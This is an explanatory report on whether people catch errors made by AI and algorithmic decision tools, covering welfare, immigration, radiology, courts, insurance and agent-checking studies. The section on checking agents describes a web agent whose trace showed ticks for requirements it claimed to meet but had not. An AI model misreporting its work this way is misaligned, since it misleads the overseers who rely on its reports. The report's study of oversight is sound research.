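Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair tool of this kind, called Smart Check. It flagged social assistance applications that seemed to need further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city trained it on historical data and gave it 15 data points, and an enforcement employee checked the applications it flagged. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* adds that none of the 15 was a sensitive characteristic. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which shows how much each input contributes to a score.

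The city tested the tool for bias before using it. The early version unfairly targeted migrants and men, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a pilot on live applications, the tool was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. According to a summary of a press investigation carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city scrapped the tool after the pilot showed it was neither fair nor effective.

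Historical data may have been part of the difficulty. As with the northern and southern files, records of past investigations contain a lot about the applications that earlier staff chose to investigate and little about the rest. The employee's check might clear an innocent applicant after an unnecessary inquiry, but it could not solve this problem because it did not cover the applications that the tool had not flagged.

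However, Amsterdam staged the work well. It tried the tool on a limited scale, measured who bore the burden and stopped when the results were poor. It also gave the journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated real applicants.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

Far less is public about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which the UK Home Office has used since 2019 or 2020. Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year filing freedom-of-information requests, describes it in *Automating the hostile environment* as an algorithm that identifies migrants and recommends them for particular decisions or enforcement action. It therefore combines prioritisation with decision support. Asian Lite (2024) reports that its inputs include ethnicity, health markers and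 criminal convictions.

The government says the tool makes the work more efficient by guiding caseworkers on what to deal with first. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that about 41,000 people facing removal action had cases within the tool's scope, and a caseload of that size has to be ordered somehow. An official who took the oldest file first would also leave urgent cases waiting.

Critics fear that caseworkers rubber-stamp the recommendations. In August 2025 Privacy International (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that migrants appeared to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. It also said that migrants knew too little about the tool to challenge it. Under European data protection law, a score can count as the decision itself if the outcome depends heavily on it.

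Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. In a separate case about information requests, the ICO ruled that the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret to protect the operation of immigration controls. This secrecy may be justified, since people could try to game a ranking if they knew its rules. But it makes it harder for outsiders to check what happens to people whom the tool ranks low or flags wrongly.

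### Faster X-ray reports, but no faster diagnosis

A large trial in English hospitals used AI to prioritise chest X-rays. A person eventually reports on every X-ray in these hospitals, so the order mainly affects how long each patient waits. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors and other primary-care staff had requested. An AI system read every image, and the person writing the report could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, the system also alerted staff to images that looked abnormal so that they could report on those first.

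The alerts cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. But they did not significantly shorten the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, which had a median of 44 days with the alerts and 46 without. The median time to a CT scan, the usual next test, was 53 days either way. The cancers also did not differ significantly in how advanced they were.

The likely reason is that the hospitals had little capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a same-day CT scan, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Prioritising a patient's X-ray does little for her if she then has to wait for the next test. The researchers advise hospitals not to include this kind of prioritisation when they install AI for chest X-rays in this setting.

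Because the researchers followed the patients afterwards, they could also count cancers in people whose X-rays had looked normal to the AI, the human reader or both:

| Human report | AI result | Lung cancers | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

Some tumours do not show up on an X-ray, so the longer delays do not necessarily reflect mistakes, and the researchers knew of only a few definite errors by readers. The 53 cancers in the third row suggest that paying more attention to the AI might have helped some patients, but following it every time would have meant acting on many false warnings. On the X-rays where the AI and the human report disagreed about something, 1,306 of the AI's warnings of a nodule, a small spot on the lung, were correct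 and 5,783 were false.

Experts reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements, but this review could not have found the 33 patients in the last row, because their cases involved no disagreement. Those cases emerged only when doctors later diagnosed the cancer, whereas a false statement in an unopened benefit file may never be discovered.

### Safeguards for each kind of tool

In the British white paper *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) defend tools that only inform. They argue that the most successful medical AI so far draws attention to important data, for example by highlighting suspicious areas on a chest X-ray or summarising a meeting. They are more worried about tools that recommend treatments, partly because the clinician may take the blame for design choices that others made. Clinicians do keep more of the judgement when a tool only informs, but a summary usually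 replaces the original, whereas a highlighted X-ray still shows the rest of the image.

A documentation tool should therefore make the original easy to check. If every sentence in a summary links to the page it came from, the caseworker can check a surprising claim in seconds and will often find that an invented one has no support. Links help much less with omissions, because nothing on the screen would lead her to page 41. Someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the full files to find those. The office could also show the summary to the claimant, who would probably notice that her consultant's letter was missing. When Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, found her own doctor using a scribe, she asked the doctor to check the transcript afterwards.

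Taylor and colleagues recommend piloting AI scribes with a quick review of errors before wider use. Their rating form took a median of 38 seconds per note, so regular spot checks need not take long. They also suggest tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily or leave unchanged, to help detect a drop in vigilance. This is worth doing, but some doctors in Biro's simulation edited a draft and still left the error in, so the number of edits should not be used to measure the share of errors doctors catch.

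For a prioritisation tool, the main safeguard is to examine some low-ranked cases at random. The benefit office could open the top 180 files and draw 20 more from the rest, and would probably lose no more than six findings a month by doing so. If the unopened files hold 40 problems, a sample of 20 will turn up about one, and if they hold 140, three or four. One month's sample would be too small to tell these two cases apart, but over ten months the totals would be roughly 10 and 35. The office should keep the random sample's results separate when it retrains the tool, because they are the only ones that do not depend on the tool's ranking. Random checks subject people whom nobody suspects to inspection, so they suit a light review of documents better than a home visit.

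Where staff will eventually reach every case, as with the X-rays, a maximum wait protects the people ranked lowest. The office could require someone to open each claim within 30 days, whatever its rank. If a high rank leads to an investigation, the office should also compare how often the tool wrongly flags people in different groups. It should repeat the comparison on live cases, since Amsterdam's correction worked before the pilot but not during it.

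## Do people catch AI errors in controlled experiments?

People catch some AI errors, but in most of the experiments below they missed about half or more. The main exception is a study of debt cases, in which reviewers caught most of the errors. The AI in that study quoted the passage behind each recommendation, so reviewers could check it quickly.

### How to measure a catch rate

The errors a reviewer misses in everyday work are hard to count because there is no list of right answers to check against. Experimenters therefore use cases whose answers they already know. In the basic design, they deliberately make some of the AI's outputs wrong, mix them with correct ones, and compare people who see these outputs with people who work unaided.

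Suppose the benefit office takes 100 old claims that a panel of experts has settled and gives a group of caseworkers a recommendation for each. It plants errors in 20 of the recommendations. The caseworkers correct 9 of these 20, a catch rate of 45 per cent. They also reject 8 of the 80 correct recommendations, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and end up with the right answer on 81 claims. A second group judges the same claims without recommendations and gets 80 right, including 16 of the 20 for which the first group received wrong recommendations.

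As in Skitka's flight experiment, the totals don't show the problem. On the 20 claims with planted errors in the AI's advice, the unaided caseworkers got 16 right and the aided ones got nine. The office needs the unaided group for comparison because caseworkers get some hard claims wrong even without bad advice.

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on three diagnoses, with and without AI help. Unaided, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. Adding an explanation to the biased predictions reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but that improvement could be due to chance.

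Many experiments lack an unaided group or report only a final score, so their results are hard to compare directly.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the lowest catch rates. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built up the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

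*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), José Daniel Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, reports how often radiologists chose the correct category after seeing an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. They departed from the other 18 to 20 per cent of right suggestions, which is the false-alarm rate. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers chose correctly 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8 per cent and very experienced readers 45.5 per cent. These are in effect their catch rates.

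At those rates, an inexperienced reader would rate about 25 of the 40 test images correctly, fewer than the 28 they would get by copying every AI suggestion. A very experienced reader would get 28 or 29. The radiologists did not read the images without the AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images with wrong suggestions they would have misjudged anyway.

An AI system can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published an eye-tracking study of this in July 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. Ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The comparison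 with unaided readings makes this stronger evidence that the AI caused the drop. Readers also spent less time looking at these cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small, and Sánchez notes that the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

### Doctors who had trained to use AI

Training did not prevent the problem in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers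 had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

Doctors who received faulty AI recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for doctors who did not. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

These averages understate the effect of faulty advice because half the cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, doctors offered faulty advice named the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the three cases with planted errors. Some of these doctors may never have opened the recommendation, so this figure does not measure how often they caught the errors.

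The comparison group received error-free advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group without AI would have separated these two effects. Sánchez also points out that every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Human advice can mislead people too. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

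### Noticing an error without changing the answer

A reviewer's final answer does not always show whether she noticed an error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured what reviewers noticed separately from their final answers. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos from one to five on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first scored the videos unaided, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with them, and could revise their own scores.

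The researchers altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. They excluded eight of these from the analysis, some because the experts' own ratings gave no clear answer, which left 26 planted errors. They had warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but had not mentioned the planted errors.

The experts flagged 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the AI's correct scores. They flagged larger errors more often, catching 29 per cent of those that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those that were off by four.

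The experts seldom changed their own scores, however, revising 21 per cent of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct. Keeping their own score was often the right response to a planted error, so the low revision rate does not necessarily show a failure to act. But the experts had formed their judgement before seeing the AI's. A caseworker who sees "refuse" on her screen before she opens the file has no earlier judgement to fall back on, so she may need to do more than notice that something is wrong.

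On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. No group rescored the videos without AI, so some of this gain may have come from taking a second look. The reference scores were also based partly on the AI's comments. When the researchers used only the experts' unaided ratings as the reference, the gain shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

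### Law students who caught most of the errors

The most encouraging result comes from a study of default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond to a claim. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 per cent of defendants respond, so a mistake in the creditor's paperwork may go unnoticed unless court staff, who have about four minutes per case, find it.

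For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Any mistakes in the assistant's output were its own, not planted by the researchers.

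Unaided students were about 88 per cent accurate on the average requirement, compared with 94 per cent for students who had the assistant. The assisted students worked about 26 per cent faster. The researchers report that they caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

They do not state a catch rate, but their accuracy figures show roughly how much catching most of the errors improved accuracy. Averaged across the seven requirements, the assistant alone was wrong on about 73 of every 1,000 checks, and the students who used it were wrong on about 63. If the students corrected 44 of the 73 errors (60 per cent), leaving 29, they must have added about 34 new errors by rejecting correct recommendations. If they caught between half and all of the errors, they rejected between about 3 and 7 per cent of the correct recommendations.

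Some serious defects still got through. When a case had a defect that should have blocked the judgment, unaided students rejected it in 8 of 11 reviews and assisted students in 9 of 11. These numbers are too small to conclude much from. The students also used the assistant for only a few hours, and reviewers might check less carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

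### Does the AI help, and would it do better alone?

People often confuse two questions about a person who works with AI. The first is whether she does better with the AI than without it, which matters to an office considering giving its caseworkers an AI tool. The second is whether she and the AI together do better than either does alone, which matters to an office considering removing its caseworkers.

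Suppose a caseworker gets 80 claims in 100 right by herself, an AI system gets 92 right, and the caseworker using the system gets 86 right. The system has helped her, but the office would get more claims right by using the system alone.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The comparison is with the stronger of the two, so the result does not mean that AI makes people worse at their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to design oversight carefully.

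Sometimes AI does not measurably help the person using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

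Newer trials show more favourable results for doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI systems as a source of second opinions, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the underlying studies varied widely and had a substantial risk of bias.

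In the debt study, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three percentage points, and less accurate on the seventh. The researchers did not show this advantage to be statistically significant. They suggest that the students and the assistant made different mistakes, so each could correct the other. Dong and colleagues' AI system, for example, noticed that a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an error that all 12 experts had missed.

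A person may be worth keeping even if the pair does worse than the system alone, because an accuracy score usually counts every error equally. For example, a caseworker may lower the score by wrongly overturning a few small deductions, yet prevent one disastrous refusal. These experiments also give the AI complete, tidy cases, which probably makes it look more accurate than it would be in practice.

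### Checking the work of agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching websites and filling in forms. A person reviewing its work may have to check dozens of actions, any of which could have spoiled the result. Agents usually leave a trace, a log of their steps and reasons, often with screenshots.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

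In the second study, the researchers tried shorter summaries of the trace. Participants caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

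The third study compared the original trace with a new display built around the checklist. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with each display. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73 per cent) with the original trace and 37 of 48 (77 per cent) with the new display.

The averages in the results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's two extra correct judgements came entirely from a fall in false alarms, from two to none. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. But when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the original. The researchers suspect that rows of green tick marks contributed to this false confidence, since a tick appeared whenever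 the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if it had not.

With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. It may also overstate how well people check agents in daily life, because many participants redid the task themselves in a browser, and several said they would want a quicker check in everyday use.

### Why the results differ

| Reviewers and task | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Effect on final accuracy |
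|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists, rating mammograms | 12 of 40, planted | 20–46%, depending on experience | 18–20% | No unaided comparison |
| 10 screening readers, finding cancers | Deliberately high | 39% of cancers the AI missed | Not stated | Unaided readers found 71% of these cancers |
| 44 doctors, diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6, planted | Not stated | Not stated | 73.3%, against 84.9% with error-free AI |
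| 12 experts, scoring videos | About a quarter, planted | 44% flagged | 10% | Average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points where nothing was planted |
| 66 law students, checking debt cases | About 7%, the AI's own | Most | Roughly 3–7% (estimate) | 88% unaided, 94% with AI |
| 12 technology workers, checking an agent | Half, the AI's own | 54% with either display | 8% with the old display, none with the new | 73% with the old display, 77% with the new |

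Expertise explains part of the variation. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 per cent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 per cent both with and without the AI.

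Experts also follow wrong AI advice, as the mammography results show. In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times.

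How easily a reviewer can check an output probably matters as well. A law student can check a quoted payment date against the original page in seconds, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis has to work through much of the case herself. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why GPT-4 helped physicians so little, although nobody has tested the idea directly. The debt study offers some support, because the students' gains were largest on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62 per cent. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and students caught only half of the six defects with or without the assistant.

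Plausible errors are harder to catch, as the video experts' results suggest, so some researchers plant subtle ones. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30 per cent of an AI system's mammogram ratings by one category, so that none was obviously wrong. Small numerical errors are often less harmful than large ones, but plausible errors can also be dangerous. One AI-drafted message attributed a child's diabetic emergency to a stomach virus.

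It also matters whether researchers planted the errors or the AI made them. Researchers can plant an error in an easy case, where a careful reviewer should notice it. The AI's own errors probably occur more often in hard cases, which reviewers also find difficult.

### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the AI's outputs were wrong. Researchers use high error rates to keep the number of reviews manageable. If a system is wrong once in 50 cases, they need about 5,000 reviews to see 100 errors. But an office would be unlikely to use a system that was wrong a third of the time, and the catch rates in these experiments may not carry over to a system that is nearly always right.

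People who see many errors may become suspicious and check more carefully. After 500 good recommendations, a caseworker has more reason to trust the next one. Similarly, Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers of medical images miss more cases as a disease becomes rarer. Breast cancer affects about 0.4 per cent of people screened in North America, but half the mammograms showed cancer in one experiment by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Looking for cancer is different from checking for AI errors, but both can involve looking for something that is almost never there. Real consequences might also make people more careful than they are in an experiment, so laboratory figures could either overstate or understate how often people catch AI errors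 in practice.

Even if reviewers behave exactly as they did in the laboratory, their effect on accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. Take the video experts' rates, a 44 per cent catch rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and suppose that a reviewer reverses every yes-or-no output she flags:

| Per 1,000 outputs | System wrong 25% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
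| Errors before review | 250 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 110 | 9 |
| New errors from false alarms | 75 | 98 |
| Errors after review | 215 | 109 |

The same reviewer improves the weaker system and makes the better one more than five times as error-prone. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. At the video experts' rates, the system would have to be wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time. An experiment that reports only a catch rate therefore leaves out half of what an office needs to know.

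In practice, a reviewer of the better system would probably not keep objecting this often. Only about one in twelve of her objections would be right, and if she learned this, she might object less. She would then raise fewer false alarms, but she might also catch a smaller share of the errors.

One trial tested reviewers on a system that was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared how pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. In 12 observations, the researchers judged that a pathologist had done harm by adopting a wrong prediction. They report this as 0.2 per cent of all observations, but it is 10 per cent of those in which the AI was wrong. That is still a much better result than in most of the experiments with planted errors.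 The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 90 per cent of the AI's errors, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without the AI too.

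## Do people catch AI errors in everyday work?

People catch some AI errors at work, but few organisations can tell how many. In the best-known success, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania often made good decisions despite faulty risk scores. But in one American city, most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

### Why everyday evidence is harder to read

An override may be a correction or a new mistake, and an office often can't tell which. Suppose an office records that caseworkers overrode 50 of 1,000 recommendations in a month. If 40 of those 50 recommendations were wrong, the caseworkers prevented 40 mistakes and made 10 new ones. If only 10 were wrong, they prevented 10 mistakes and made 40.

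Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, but they reveal some errors more often than others. Claimants may appeal a wrongful refusal but have no reason to complain about a wrongful approval. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Organisations sometimes re-examine old decisions, as Michigan did with its unemployment system's fraud findings. Without such evidence, researchers need another way to tell whether people who overrule an AI are correcting its mistakes or making new ones.

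### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County created a chance to study whether people catch AI errors in everyday work. The county's hotline staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used hundreds of items in public records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported to the hotline again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

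Some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls that staff were legally required to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

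Staff used the tool, investigating 71 per cent of calls with the mandatory label, compared with 58 per cent of calls that would have received it before the tool was introduced. But they did not simply follow the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range, which supports the staff's choices.

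Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. The gap suggests that they recognised some of the exaggerated scores. Some families in the mislabelled calls may also have needed a visit for reasons that the score did not cover. Among calls without the label, the researchers found no comparable tendency to discount exaggerated scores.

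The staff heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. Those records still showed the correct history even when the score had treated it as zero. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

This result differs slightly from catching an error, because a worker who heard an alarming call and read a long family history could send someone to investigate without suspecting that the score was wrong. The tool displayed only the final score, not its inputs. The researchers think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

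The study is limited because the recalculated score is itself a prediction, so a decision that matches it may be wrong. It also provides little evidence about children whom the hotline should have helped but did not, because social workers visited only the families whom staff chose to investigate.

### Judges who override risk scores

American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges, like the hotline staff, may disagree with it.

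The Intercept (2020) describes a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, of what happened after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. In the first months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. This shows that the tool's influence faded, but not whether the judges were right to depart from it.

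McKay's *Who decides?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2025) describes how adding a recommendation to the risk prediction changed Kentucky judges' bail decisions, even though the predictions stayed the same. According to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, Kentucky judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges improve decisions when they override an algorithm's recommendations. They studied a US city where judges received a risk score and a release recommendation for each defendant between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they estimated this from differences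 between judges who handled comparable cases.

They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no more accurate than overriding the algorithm for the same number of defendants chosen at random. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking details of a case.

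A court that looked only at the average judge would miss the few whose overrides are valuable. But accuracy here means correctly predicting pretrial misconduct, and a judge may have other reasons for releasing someone, such as the harm a month in jail would do to the defendant's children.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court received a risk assessment in some cases but not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the assessment had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues), found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the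 humans did.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the courts had different tools and judges and the researchers measured different things. Angelova and her co-authors studied overrides, whereas the Wisconsin analysis covered all bail decisions. Either result might not hold in a third court.

Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), drawing on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, reports that judges cited the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.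 A high agreement rate in such a court could reflect political caution as much as careful checking.

### Insurance reviewers and their targets

Two American health insurers have faced accusations that their reviewers had little chance to disagree with a system at all.

The first case is nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's estimates, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. The earlier target had been 3 per cent.

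UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

If staff did work to that target, their close agreement with the algorithm would show only that they had met it. A caseworker who is marked down for departing from the recommendation has a reason not to read page 41.

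In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit in a federal court in Minnesota, patients' families allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the low appeal rate suggests that appeals would leave most mistakes uncorrected. The reversal rate still cannot be read as the algorithm's error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

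Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that Cigna's rules do not accept. A company doctor then signs the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents, that doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that the doctors approved denials in batches without opening the files.

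Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx uses simple sorting technology rather than AI and speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. A patient may still receive the bill, however. Patients brought a class action in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to go ahead.

At 1.2 seconds per case, a doctor could not have read a medical record, so the signature is not evidence that anyone checked the denial. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little to this conclusion. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules, but we cannot tell how many from the doctors' agreement.

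### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' work rather than having clinicians check the AI's. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As an officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult reads it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but has to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing, and can still leave the plan unchanged.

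One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Penda had assigned officers to the two groups at random within each clinic. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

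The early results were much weaker. During the first month, the officers often acknowledged a red alert and carried on. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran in shadow mode and nobody saw its alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent that month, which could have been due to chance.

Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told officers how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who could not. The officers who could see the alerts also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits with a red signal on the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent.

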